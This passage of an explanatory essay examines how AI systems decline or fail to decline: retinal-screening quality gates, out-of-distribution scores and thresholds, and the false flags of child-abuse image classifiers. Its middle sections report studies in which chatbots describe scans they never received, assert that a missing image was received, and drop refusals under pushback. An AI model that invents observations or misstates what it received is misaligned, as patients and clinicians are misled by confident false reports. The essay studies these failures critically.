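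These are strong results for a program working in ordinary clinics, but they are less informative about refusals. The trial referred 2,412 patients (31.5%), but that total combines referrals for retinopathy, swelling at the centre of the retina, poor eyesight and ungradable images. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* (2026) reports that between 8% and 39% of the trial's images failed the quality standard. If that range reflects differences between clinics, a national average would be of very little use to a particular clinic in estimating how many of its patients the program would turn away.

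In *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy* (2022), a comment published with the trial, Yuan and Lee described several of the supposed benefits as "implied but unproven". One was that software would be more objective than hurried staff in judging which images are ungradable. They also warned that more screening achieves little if referred patients can't get treatment.

Google has since begun licensing the model. In *How AI is making eyesight-saving care more accessible in resource-constrained settings*, it announced in October 2024 that three companies would seek local approvals and aim for 6 million free screenings in India and Thailand over ten years. Wang (2025), Google's director for Thailand, wrote in *Google and Perceptra partner for 1 million AI screenings* that about 1 million of those were planned for Thailand through the company Perceptra. Hassidim and Chou (2026)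 reported in *Google Research at The Check Up* that the model had supported more than a million screenings across India, Thailand and Australia by March 2026. None of these announcements includes a refusal rate.

The Thai health ministry is also working with the drug company Bayer on AI retinal screening for 4 million people, according to a press release that the news site Sanook carried in November 2026. A refusal rate of even 8% of patients would leave 320,000 people needing another photograph, a specialist's opinion or a journey.

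### Accuracy without the patients who could not be graded

Some screening devices in the United States are "autonomous", which means that no doctor reviews the images at the point of care and the manufacturer accepts contractual liability, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (2026). The Food and Drug Administration authorised the first, IDx-DR, in 2018, and its maker now sells it as LumineticsCore. The device has a built-in quality check, so it too returns no result for some patients.

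The trial behind the authorisation was *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018), which enrolled 900 people at primary care clinics. The device detected retinopathy that was more than mild with a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. It could grade 96.1% of patients.

The American figure looks far better than the Thai one, but it is a share of patients rather than photographs. If each patient needs a good photograph of both eyes, refusing a fifth of photographs affects about 20% of patients when both photographs always fail together and 36% when they fail independently. The American operators had also taken a standard training course before the trial, and they were probably not photographing dozens of people an hour.

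Studies like these normally calculate sensitivity only from patients whose images the software could grade. This makes the software look better than it is because the excluded patients are often sicker. Cataracts and small pupils, for instance, spoil photographs, and both are common in older people with diabetes. *Diabetic Retinopathy Assessment Variability Among Eye Care Providers* cites research in which half of the patients with ungradable images had significant eye disease.

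The table applies this to 1,000 patients. It assumes that 23.8% of gradable patients have the disease, as in the pivotal trial, that the device detects 87.2% of those cases, and that half of the patients whose photographs it refuses have the disease. The middle column uses a figure from a trial in young people with diabetes, in which only 22% of those referred to an eye care provider in the usual way completed the examination. The last column assumes that specialists detect every case.

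| Patients refused | Disease found if no refused patient sees a specialist | If 22% do | If all do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.9% | 80% | 82% | 88% |
| 20% | 57% | 65% | 92% |

The device's accuracy on gradable images is the same in every cell. At a refusal rate of 3.9%, the published sensitivity is a reasonable guide to what a clinic will achieve. At 20%, the result depends mostly on whether the refused patients get examined. Referring all of them to a specialist finds the most disease, but it also sends 100 people without disease, in addition to about 57 whom the device flags by mistake.

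Half is probably too high for retinopathy alone, since the research counted all significant eye disease. To find its own figure, a clinic has to follow up the people whose photographs it could not grade. In Thailand, Ruamviboonsuk, Thongthong and Amornpetchsathaporn have worked on a system that combines AI screening with referral tracking. A fast result may also help. *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, 2026) reports that people who had AI-supported screening were almost twice as likely to attend specialist follow-up.

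England has tested a design in which a false alarm does the patient much less harm, because the software sorts the photographs first and human graders in the same programme then check everything it flags. Retinal Physician describes an evaluation of eight systems on about 200,000 screening visits. They wrongly flagged between 4.3% and 61.4% of visits with no visible retinopathy. The best system would have removed 77% of visits from the graders' queue and the worst 26%, so a cautious system there mainly wastes the graders' time. This design only works in a country with enough graders, and a shortage of graders was Thailand's original problem.

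### A good picture and a familiar picture

Google's quality gate checks whether a photograph is clear enough to grade, while a detector of unfamiliar inputs checks whether it resembles the model's training photographs.

A check for image quality and a detector for unfamiliar images can disagree. A sharp picture of a cat could pass a quality check that measures only focus and brightness, though a good detector should reject it. A detector may accept a blurred photograph of a retina if its training data included many like it, even when the photograph is too poor to grade. A sharp photograph can also come from an unfamiliar camera. This matters in Thailand, where *Influence of Different Types of Retinal Cameras* lists seven camera models in the national programme, with resolutions from 2 to 18 megapixels. If no photograph arrives, a simple check for the file is enough.

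Developers can train a quality gate as they would any other classifier, to sort pictures into "gradable" and "ungradable". *Deep learning for gradability classification of handheld, non-mydriatic retinal images* describes a gate trained on labels from two junior eye specialists, who counted a picture as gradable only if it showed the whole optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. A gate trained this way learns the labelers' standard, which may not suit another clinic. The researchers chose a small network that could run on a portable camera. In the Thai clinics, a gate on the camera would have let the nurse retake a bad picture without waiting for an upload.

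A detector is harder to train because nobody can collect examples of every kind of unfamiliar input. Most detectors therefore calculate a score from a network trained for another purpose, such as grading retinas. Three such scores are common.

The simplest is the maximum softmax probability, which is the classifier's ordinary confidence score:

$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_k \, p_k(x)$$

Here p_k(x) is the softmax probability of category k for image x. The detector flags the image if the score is low. Computing the score takes almost no extra work, but the detector fails whenever the network assigns high confidence to an unfamiliar image, as Hein and colleagues' network did with house numbers.

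The second score is a distance in feature space. Before a network calculates its logits, it turns the image into a list of numbers, h(x), called features. The developers compute the average list μ_k for each category of training images and a matrix Σ that records how much the features normally vary, alone and together. The usual distance, named after the statistician Mahalanobis, is

$$D(x) = \min_k \,(h(x)-\mu_k)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h(x)-\mu_k)$$

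A large D means the image is far from every category. Dividing by the normal variation makes the same difference count for less when a feature normally varies more. If a feature averages 5 and has a value of 9 in a new image, the squared distance is 16 when the standard deviation is 1, but only 1 when the standard deviation is 4.

The third is the energy score:

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_{k} e^{z_k(x)}$$

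Here z_k(x) is the logit for category k. Familiar images tend to produce large logits and so a low energy. Unlike softmax, energy changes when all the logits rise by the same amount. Two images with logits (2, 0) and (12, 10) both get a confidence of 88%, but their energies are −2.1 and −12.1. A detector using energy would treat the first image as less familiar, while one using confidence would score both the same.

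### Choosing a cut-off

All three scores need a threshold. Developers often set it so that the detector accepts 95% of good images, then count how many unfamiliar ones it also accepts.

Suppose higher scores mean more familiar images, and good retinal photographs average 10 with a standard deviation of 2. If the scores follow a bell curve, 95% of these photographs score above 6.7, so that becomes the cut-off. If some unfamiliar pictures average 6 with the same spread, about 36% of them will also get through.

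The next table shows what would happen to 10,000 photographs, of which 100 are unfamiliar.

| Good images kept | Good images refused | Unfamiliar images let through | Share of refusals that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 990 | 24 | 7% |
| 95% | 495 | 36 | 11% |
| 99% | 99 | 63 | 27% |

When the detector is set to accept the usual 95% of familiar pictures, about nine refusals in ten are mistakes, because unfamiliar pictures are rare. If the errors are independent, a patient with two good photographs has nearly a 10% chance of having at least one refused. Staff who see that many mistaken refusals may start working around the detector, much as the Thai nurses tried to edit rejected pictures.

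The result also depends on which unfamiliar pictures the developers test. If the pictures average 9 instead of 6, because they come from a slightly different camera or show a similar disease, 87% get through at the same cut-off. If they average 2, as pictures of cats might, fewer than 1% get through. A detector can therefore do very well on a test made up of cat pictures and be nearly useless against the unfamiliar pictures a clinic is likely to produce.

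### Whether detectors measure the right thing

A better score might separate the two groups more cleanly, but Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the problem lies in what the scores measure. Some methods treat a classifier's uncertainty as a sign that an input is unfamiliar, and others treat distance in feature space that way, although neither is the same as unfamiliarity.

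A good classifier's output will be uncertain for a retina on the border between mild and moderate disease, even if its training data included many such retinas. A picture unlike the training data can produce large logits for one category. If the two images get the same score, no cut-off on that score can accept one and refuse the other.

Distance in feature space has a similar weakness. Training a network to grade retinopathy preserves information that helps with grading, but not necessarily anything else. The network may therefore encode a retina with some other disease almost exactly like a healthy one. If two images have the same features, no formula applied to those features can separate them. Conversely, a harmless change of camera may move the features a long way.

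Li and colleagues conclude that these errors are irreducible, and that the mismatch remains even with the usual improvements, such as larger models, more data, combining features with logits, and training on examples of unfamiliar inputs. Hein and colleagues' experiment with added noise images fits this, since the retrained network stayed confident about ordinary photographs of things it had never learned. Li and colleagues also find limitations in models that try to learn directly how probable an image is.

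The objection is convincing if the aim is to find unfamiliar inputs. But a clinic mostly wants to know whether the program's answer is likely to be wrong, and uncertainty is a sensible thing to measure for that purpose. The borderline retina should get a second look even though it is familiar, and the program should grade a sharp picture from a new camera if it grades such pictures well. A clinic could keep the confidence score as a warning of ordinary errors, after checking it against specialists' diagnoses on its own photographs, but the score would still miss confident mistakes.

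For unfamiliar images, a clinic may do better with narrow checks than with a general detector. The pictures that reach a retinal program by mistake are fairly predictable: the front of the eye, the same eye twice, or a scanned document. Developers can collect examples of each and train a classifier to reject them, though it may miss mistakes they did not foresee. If the image file records the camera model, the software can also refuse photographs from untested camera models, without estimating how familiar the images look. This rule would also reject some good pictures, but the clinic could fix that by testing the camera once.

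## Chatbots that diagnose from images they never received

Google's eye-screening program can reject a photograph because its developers built in a quality check. Chatbots that accept pictures run on vision-language models, which take in text and images and reply in text. If the picture doesn't reach the model, the model often answers the question as if it had received the picture.

In March 2026, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues at Stanford University measured how often this happens. For their paper *Mirage*, they sent leading models 200 questions about images without attaching any. Asked about diabetic retinopathy, Gemini 2.5 Pro described small haemorrhages and yellowish deposits near the centre of a retina. Gemini 3 Pro reported a stroke on a brain scan and GPT-5 reported a normal chest X-ray, though neither image existed.

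### How often the models answered

The questions covered 20 subjects, from X-rays to car number plates, and gave no hint that an image was missing. GPT-5 then marked whether each reply mentioned the missing image or expressed any doubt. The researchers used the term "mirage" for a reply that did neither. They tested versions of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and on average more than 60% of the replies were mirages. For most models the rate rose to 90–100% when the researchers added a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence.

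This way of counting may exaggerate the rate a little, since it would also count refusals made for unrelated reasons as mirages. The rates also come from the interface that software developers use. In the ordinary chat apps, the models mentioned the missing image more often, until the researchers added the line "Number of attachments: 1". That line was false, but a hospital's software could produce one like it after a failed upload.

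In a separate test that included a similar line, the team asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis 200 times for each of five kinds of medical image. Most replies named a disease, while the rest said "normal" or gave no diagnosis. Heart attacks and melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, were among the most common diagnoses. A screening classifier guessing without an image would usually answer "healthy", but a language model may give an alarming diagnosis because it learns from text, and people probably write far more about diseased scans than about healthy ones.

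### Benchmark scores without the images

Developers usually measure how well a model reads images with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Asadi and colleagues tested four models on six benchmarks, with and without the images. Without them, the models kept 70–80% of their scores on average. The share kept ranged from 60% to 99% across individual benchmarks, with the medical ones towards the top.

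Lucky guesses account for part of the score that models keep without images. On MedXpertQA-MM, a medical benchmark with five options per question, GPT-5.1 correctly answered 65.5% of the questions with the images and 44% without them, so it kept 67% of its score. Random guessing would score 20%, and after subtracting that from both figures, the model still kept 52%. The prompts for most of these benchmarks also told the model to select exactly one answer, so the scores measure how well a model can answer from the text alone, but not whether it would have declined if the prompt had allowed it.

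The researchers then trained a small model that could not process images, a version of Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion weights. They used 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, the largest benchmark of questions about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On test questions it had not seen, the model beat all the leading models and scored over 10% higher than radiologists on average. Training on the same benchmark gave it an advantage, but this training could only help because the questions contained clues to their answers.

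To compare how much models gain from the images, the team removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without an image, about three-quarters of the total. On the remaining questions in MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark, GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, which is worse than guessing among five options. Removing questions whose wording suggests the right answer leaves too many whose wording suggests a wrong one, so the low score doesn't prove that the model cannot use images.

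### Why an instruction to guess lowered the scores

GPT-5.1 also did worse on three benchmarks when the researchers told it that the image had been removed and asked it to guess. On MMMU-Pro, a test of 30 academic subjects, it scored lower with this warning in 23 subjects and higher in five. The model had the same information about the answer both times, so the difference must come from how it used the text.

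Asadi and colleagues suggest that the model works in two ways. With the warning, it reasons cautiously from the obvious clues in the question. Without the warning, it generates a description of an image that would fit the question, which seems to bring in associations that cautious reasoning misses, including patterns in how a benchmark's questions are worded. Naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on two benchmarks, which fits the idea that such patterns matter.

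The researchers did not look inside the models, and they describe this explanation as a hypothesis. The instruction to guess also asked for a reason, and even small changes in wording can shift scores. Still, the result matters to people who write benchmarks. They often ask a model to guess without the image to find questions that do not need one, and that test will miss some of those questions.

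### Diagnoses that vary with age, sex and race

In *Hearsay*, Vohra (2026), a master's student at Carnegie Mellon University, studied what determines the diagnosis a model invents. Vohra sent Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro requests about a chest X-ray, a brain scan or a skin mole. Vohra wrote in each request that one image was attached, though none was. Most requests also described the patient as a man or woman, aged 32 or 65, and white, Black or brown. The models had to fill in a form but could leave the diagnosis blank.

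Chatbots named a disease in 18% of about 11,700 responses about images they never received, according to the university's report on the study, *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data* (Sapio, 2026). Vohra's detailed results imply rates of about 50% for GPT-5.4, about 4% for Claude and less than 1% for Gemini.

Claude never diagnosed the mole when the request did not describe the patient. When Vohra added "I am a 65-year-old white man", it answered melanoma 94 times out of 100. For a white woman of the same age, it answered melanoma five times. GPT-5.4 named sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that often affects the lungs, in 77% of its responses about the chest X-rays of 32-year-old Black men and women. For white men of that age, its most common answer was a collapsed lung.

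Melanoma is more common in older white men, and sarcoidosis in Black Americans. Vohra says the test cannot separate prejudice in the training text from a sensible use of base rates. But the size of the numbers is evidence against sensible use. Sapio cites an estimate that fewer than one mole in 10,000 becomes a melanoma. People ask about moles that worry them, so the rate among those will be higher, but nowhere near 94%.

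Claude's behaviour also depended on the wording of the request. When the request referred to a "skin lesion" instead of a "skin mole", Claude declined all 100 times, while GPT-5.4 responded much as before. A hospital that tested Claude only with "skin lesion" would have concluded that it was safe.

### Text that outweighs the scan

A model can also neglect an image it does receive. In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026) gave models chest X-rays with text from the patients' records and asked whether each X-ray was normal. Half of the 1,000 cases were normal. The researchers then replaced either the text or the X-ray with that of a patient with the opposite diagnosis.

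| What the model received | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Matching X-ray and text | 83% | 83% |
| Text only | 83% | 83% |
| X-ray only | 67% | 68% |
| Opposite X-ray, original text | 82% | 82% |
| Original X-ray, opposite text | 18% | 17% |

A program that ignored the X-ray and got 83% right from the matching text would get 17% right from the opposite text, almost exactly what these models scored. The models could get some information from an X-ray alone, but they hardly used it when they also had text.

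Text from a medical record is good evidence for doctors too, but a doctor who saw a report of fluid on the lungs beside an X-ray showing none should suspect a filing error. Models seldom report such conflicts. In *The Illusion of Clinical Reasoning* (2025), the best of several older models detected 35% of mismatches between the text and the image, and GPT-4o detected 8.8%. Merely irrelevant text did less damage to the strongest models. In tests by Restrepo and colleagues, five unrelated reports lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 86% to 84%.

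### Why training favours an answer

Developers commonly build a vision-language model by taking a language model already trained on a large amount of text and training it further on images paired with questions and answers. If the question alone is enough to predict the answer, the model can reduce its training error without using the image. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) points out that ordinary training also never includes blank or unrelated images, so the model isn't taught how to respond to them.

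Rewarding correct answers can make this problem worse. Cohere Labs' *When AI Doctors "See" What Isn't There* describes a model trained with rewards for correct answers to text questions. On a benchmark of microscope images, it then scored 65% with the wrong images and 56% with the right ones.

Scoring adds another incentive to guess. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at OpenAI, compare models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". On such an exam, guessing is always the better choice. They checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gives partial credit.

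They propose to state a confidence target t in each question and to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model with probability p of being right then gains by answering only if

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0, \quad\text{which is the same as}\quad p > t$$

With a target of 90%, the penalty for a mistake is nine points. A model that is 80% likely to be right would lose a point on average by answering, so it should decline. Kang and colleagues used a four-point penalty, which corresponds to a target of 80%.

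*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that the people who rate answers for training often prefer confident, fluent ones, so training can reward a plausible made-up answer more than "I don't know."

Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found that extra training in reasoning can make models less likely to decline questions they should not answer. It tested 20 models on more than 35,000 text questions that have no proper answer, such as how much of a drug to give a dog when the dose depends on its weight and the weight is not given. Two models with extra training in reasoning declined 24% less often, on average, than the models they were built from. Allowing more reasoning made answers to solvable problems more accurate but did not increase abstention, and on some questions reduced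 it. The written reasoning often expressed doubt that the final answer left out.

That may be due to how developers trained those models rather than to reasoning itself. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged in *Introducing GPT-5* that rewards in training can teach reasoning models to be overconfident. It reported that when it removed the images from a benchmark about charts, its older reasoning model, o3, still gave confident answers 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.

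### Tests of newer models

OpenAI's 9% is hard to reconcile with the Stanford results for the same generation of models. Later results differ just as much. *Detect Before You Leap* (June 2026) found mirage rates between 57% and 75% across 14 models. In *Conviction Without Evidence* (October 2026), Felizzi, Causio and colleagues gave a leading model 60 questions from Italy's state medical exam and replaced each medical image with a white rectangle. The model answered at least 54 of them, although the instructions explicitly allowed it to decline.

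| Test | Model | Image | Answered anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o3 | None | 86.7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | None | 9% |
| Asadi and colleagues | GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and others | None | Over 60% on average |
| Vohra | GPT-5.4 | None | About 50% |
| Vohra | Claude Opus 4.7 | None | About 4% |
| Vohra | Gemini 3.1 Pro | None | Under 1% |
| Felizzi and colleagues | Unnamed leading model | Blank | 90–93% |

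Each team asked different questions in a different format, so the table does not show a trend. Gemini 3 Pro usually named a disease when the Stanford team asked for a diagnosis, but Gemini 3.1 Pro almost never did when Vohra asked in nearly the same words. The newer model may be better, or Vohra's form may have helped by offering an empty field. Anyone who wants to use one of these models in a clinic therefore has to test it with that clinic's prompts and software.

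### What a patient or doctor could notice

None of these experiments showed the invented diagnoses to patients or doctors to see who would notice, and none reports a real case in which somebody acted on one. Asadi and colleagues describe harm only as a possibility. The lack of reported cases is weak reassurance, because a patient whose upload failed would have no obvious reason to suspect the failure.

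A doctor who has the scan open can compare it with the description, and a patient might notice if the reply puts a mole on the wrong arm. Without such an error, it is hard to tell from the reply alone that the description was invented, because it reads just like a real one.

Users also can't reliably detect a missing image by asking the model whether it is sure. When Felizzi and colleagues asked, the model changed 62.5% of its answers based on real images and 51.8% of those based on blank ones. It changed nearly all answers of both kinds when told that three specialists disagreed. A user who challenges the model could also cause it to abandon a correct diagnosis.

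Some replies contain a warning. In the Italian test, the model mentioned the blank image in 35 of its 60 first replies but still answered confidently in 29 of those. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports a similar split in reasoning models, which encode internally that a problem has no solution but answer it anyway. In 62 of Claude's 94 melanoma diagnoses, the explanation acknowledged that there was no image, but the diagnosis field still named the disease. A person who read the whole response would have seen the warning, but a program that copied only the diagnosis into a patient's record would have dropped it.

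Confident wording may make it harder to notice that a chatbot never received an image. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* describes raters who often preferred confident, fluent answers. An invented scan report is usually both, so readers may trust it more than they should.

### Checks on the file and changes to the model

The simplest remedy is for the software around the model to check that an image has arrived before sending the model the question. This would have stopped every invented diagnosis in the Stanford and Carnegie Mellon tests, provided the software checked for the file itself and not for text indicating that one was attached. If several programs handle a case in turn, each has to check, because one of them may pass on only the description of the patient.

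A blank picture would get through, but *Detect Before You Leap* notes that a simple test of the pixels can catch it. The paper treats real but unrelated pictures as the main difficulty. The hardest case is another patient's chest X-ray, which is the right kind of image and may be sharp. A quality gate like the one in the Thai clinics would accept it. To catch the mismatch, the software would have to compare the patient's identity in the image file with the identity in the request.

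Vohra found that requiring the model to state whether it had received an image did not work. The form had a field for this, and the model had filled in "true" in every response that named a disease. Vohra suggests blocking any diagnosis when the field is "false", but that would not have blocked any of these diagnoses. The rule could work if the software, rather than the model, filled in the field. The screen could also show a small copy of the image the model received, so that the user could spot a missing or wrong one.

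Software can also run the question twice, with and without the image, and flag answers that do not change. Asadi and colleagues report that a heart-imaging system that used this kind of comparison and other cross-checks had no mirages and kept its diagnostic accuracy. The extra runs take time and cost money. An unchanged answer can also be sound, since a scan may confirm what the patient's symptoms already suggested.

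Developers can train models to decline to answer when an image is unsuitable. The method in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* reduced the rate of mirages on unsuitable images from 45–88% to 3–18% across ten models, and eliminated mirages on blank images. Most of the remaining mirages involved wrong images of the right kind. The trained models also refused some valid images.

The scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues propose would give developers a reason to do such training. An image benchmark could leave out some of the pictures and, for those questions, award the point only for a request to see them. Instructions can help in the meantime. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a prompt describing when to decline increased abstention without causing many needless refusals. But the Italian test suggests that a model's refusal may not last through a conversation. The model declined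 four to six of the questions with blank images, then answered all of them when the user pushed back.

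## A father's medical photographs and the detection of child-abuse images

*A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* (The New York Times, 2022) reports that Google's software for detecting child-abuse images flagged a father in San Francisco over photos he had taken for his toddler's doctor. The photos were sharp, but they did not show why he had taken them. A Google reviewer agreed with the software. Police investigated the father and cleared him, but Google kept his account closed.

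### Cleared by the police, locked out by Google

One Friday night in February 2021 the father, whom the newspaper calls Mark, noticed that his toddler's genitals were swollen and took photographs with his Android phone to track the swelling. His wife called a nurse, who asked for photographs so that a doctor could see them before a video appointment the next morning. She sent the clinic a few of Mark's. The doctor prescribed antibiotics, which cleared up the problem. But the phone had also copied the pictures to Google's servers. Two days later Google disabled Mark's account, citing "harmful content" that might be illegal.

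Mark lost his email, his contacts and the record of his son's first years. He also lost his phone number, because Google was his phone company, and without it he could not receive security codes for other accounts. He had once worked as an engineer on a tool for removing videos, so he expected a person to correct the mistake. He appealed and explained the infection, but Google turned him down a few days later without giving a reason.

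Within a week of the photographs, San Francisco police had obtained Mark's searches, location history, messages and files from Google under a warrant. He learned this from a letter in December. The investigator, Nicholas Hillard, had concluded that "no crime occurred". Hillard had tried to contact him, but Mark's phone number and email address no longer worked. Mark sent Google the police report, and Google refused him again.

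In Houston, a father named Cassio photographed his son's infection at a paediatrician's request and sent the pictures to his wife through Google's chat service. Google disabled his account while he was buying a house. That autumn, a detective called him in and quickly cleared him after seeing his messages with the paediatrician. Pixel Envy's *From 2022, on Google's Account Locking Practices* reports that neither father got his account back, though one recovered some of his data from the police.

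Google stood by both decisions. Claire Lilley, its head of child safety operations, told the newspaper that Google had consulted paediatricians so that its reviewers would recognise medical conditions. She said the reviewers had seen no rash or redness in Mark's photographs. A search of his account had also turned up a six-month-old video of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark did not remember the video, but thought he had probably filmed his wife and son one morning.

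The video makes Google's position easier to understand, but it only weakly supports the first decision. Reviewers found it because they already suspected Mark. Suspicion can change how people judge an ambiguous picture, as it did in the face-matching experiments. The police had everything Google had, including the explanation, and found no abuse.

### Copies of known images and new ones

Companies search for abusive images in two ways. Hash matching finds copies of images that someone has already judged. Software converts each confirmed image into a short code, called a hash, and adds it to a list. It then computes the hash of every new upload and flags the upload if

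$$\min_{i}\; d\bigl(h(x),\,h_i\bigr) \le \tau$$

Here h(x) is the upload's hash, h_i is a hash on the list, d measures how much two hashes differ, and τ is the largest difference the company accepts. With τ at zero, only identical hashes match. Microsoft's PhotoDNA, released in 2009, also recognises copies with small alterations. A larger τ matches more altered copies but also more unrelated pictures.

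The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for reports of child abuse online, shares a list of more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. Checking a billion uploads against that list takes about 12 million billion comparisons. Even a false-match rate of one in a trillion would produce about 12,000 false matches. A face search in a huge gallery finds lookalikes for the same reason.

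A picture added to the list by mistake will also cause a false match every time someone uploads it, so NCMEC's analysts check an image at least three times before adding its hash. When Mark's wife learned that NCMEC adds newly reported images to the list, she deleted the photographs from her iPhone for fear that Apple would flag her too.

Hash matching cannot find a photograph that nobody has reported before. In 2018 Google introduced a classifier that can detect abuse in new pictures, and it flagged both fathers' photographs. Google trained it on potentially illegal images from users' accounts and on innocent ones, so that it would not flag babies in the bath or children running through sprinklers.

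A close-up taken for a doctor is difficult for such a classifier to judge. It is sharp, and it shows much of what illegal images show. If the training data included few medical close-ups labelled as innocent, the most similar examples would be images of abuse, and the classifier would probably give the photograph a high score. The Times reporter, who saw Mark's photographs, thought the decision to flag them was understandable.

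### What the picture leaves out

Adding medical photographs to the training data would help only partly, because a father and an abuser can take the same picture, and a model that sees only the pixels has to give both the same score. Better calibration would make that score reflect more accurately how often such pictures are abusive, but it would not distinguish the two cases. The law does distinguish them, according to Carissa Byrne Hessick, a law professor who writes about these crimes. She told the Times that medical images do not qualify as abusive because people take them for nonsexual reasons.

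A reviewer who sees only the image has the same problem. Google's reviewers looked for a rash, but a swelling can occur without one. The nurse's request and the prescription, both in the clinic's records, would have shown that the photographs were taken for medical reasons. In the Houston case, a detective established this by reading a few messages.

Context can also count against someone who holds an innocent picture. Dave Willner, who has worked on safety at several technology companies, said in a later Times article carried by the NZ Herald that paedophiles collect and share photographs that parents took innocently. Even a reviewer who could recognise every family photograph would still need to know who had each one and why.

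### Why most flags are wrong when abuse is rare

Suppose a company scans a billion images, of which one in a million is abusive. Its classifier catches 90% of the abusive images and wrongly flags one innocent image in 100,000. It therefore flags 900 of the 1,000 abusive images and about 10,000 innocent ones. Only about 8% of the flags are right, because an abusive image is 90,000 times as likely to be flagged as an innocent one, but innocent images are about a million times as common.

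The next table shows how much the result depends on the assumptions. In every row, the company scans a billion images and the classifier catches 90% of the abusive ones.

| Abusive images | False alarms among innocent images | True flags | False flags | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | 900 | 10,000 | 8% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 million | 900 | 1,000 | 47% |
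| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 | 47% |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% |

Amazon's results were worse than any of these. In 2025 its AI division sent NCMEC about 1.1 million reports after scanning data for training AI models. People at Amazon later reviewed the detections and confirmed only 4,376, and 99.6% of the reports were false positives, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026). The reports named no suspects, so they probably did not lead police to anyone innocent. Amazon has withdrawn the false reports and now has people check such detections before it reports them.

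Human review removes most false flags, but it removes some kinds much better than others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 of the 10,000 false flags in the first example are medical or family photographs that closely resemble illegal ones. Reviewers reject 99% of the other 9,800 but only half of these 200, and they confirm 95% of the true flags. The company then reports 855 abusive images and 198 innocent ones, so 81% of its reports are correct. But the medical and family photographs, which were 2% of the false flags, are about half of the wrong reports (100 of 198).

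### From the company to the police

US law requires a company that learns of an apparent violation to report it to NCMEC's CyberTipline, but does not require companies to scan for violations. A company that knowingly fails to report one can be fined. NCMEC adds information such as the approximate location of the user's internet address and passes the report to the police. It received 21.3 million reports in 2025, and 77% concerned users outside the United States.

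NCMEC labels a report a "referral" if the company has supplied enough information for police to act on, usually the user's details, the imagery and a possible location. It labels a report "informational" if the company has supplied too little or the image is a viral one that people have reported many times.

NCMEC's analysts concentrate on images they have not seen before, because the child may still be in danger. That makes sense, but it also gives priority to images that classifiers have flagged by mistake, since a parent's photograph is always new to the analysts. NCMEC said it had alerted authorities to more than 4,260 potential new child victims in 2021, a total that included Mark's and Cassio's sons.

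### Whether anyone opened the file

A report may also record whether anyone looked at the file, which affects what US police can do next. In 2015 Google's software matched four of Luke Wilson's email attachments with hashes of known images and automatically sent a report that labelled each file "A1", an industry code for a sex act involving a child who has not reached puberty. No Google employee had opened the attachments, and NCMEC noted that its staff had not opened them either. The U.S. District Court that tried Wilson quoted Google's explanation that the company reports some matches without reviewing the image again.

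An officer in San Diego then opened the files without a warrant. He described them in applications for warrants to search Wilson's email account and home, where police found thousands more images. The court convicted Wilson and sentenced him to 11 years in prison.

The Ninth Circuit overturned the conviction. In *United States v. Wilson*, Berzon (2021) wrote that the Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government but not by private companies. Police may therefore repeat a search that a company has already made, but they need a warrant to go further. Berzon rejected the government's argument that Google's scan was equivalent to a full view of the images, because "A1" indicated only the child's rough age and the type of act, and the officer learned much more by looking. She compared the label to the descriptions on film boxes in a 1980 Supreme Court case, which did not entitle the FBI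 to watch the films without a warrant.

Google had apparently kept only the hashes of the earlier images, so nobody could show that Wilson's files were exact duplicates. Even if they were, Berzon wrote, an employee looking at someone else's copy would not have reduced Wilson's right to privacy in his own.

San Diego's task force now gets a warrant before opening a file that the company has not viewed. Other courts have reached different conclusions. In 2020, a California appeals court had allowed the search of the same four files, and Inside Privacy's *Ninth Circuit's Interpretation of Private Search Exception to the Fourth Amendment* (2021) describes growing tension among federal appeals courts.

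Berzon also agreed with the trial judge that police might have obtained a warrant without opening the files if they had explained more about Google's screening. This gives companies a reason to measure the error rates of hash matches and classifier flags separately and include them in reports, because a judge needs those rates to tell how much weight a label deserves.

The ruling protects privacy more than it improves accuracy. The match in Wilson's case was correct even though nobody had looked at his files. A reviewer did look at Mark's and repeated the system's mistake, so requiring someone to view the file would not have helped him.

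### Wrongful bans at Meta

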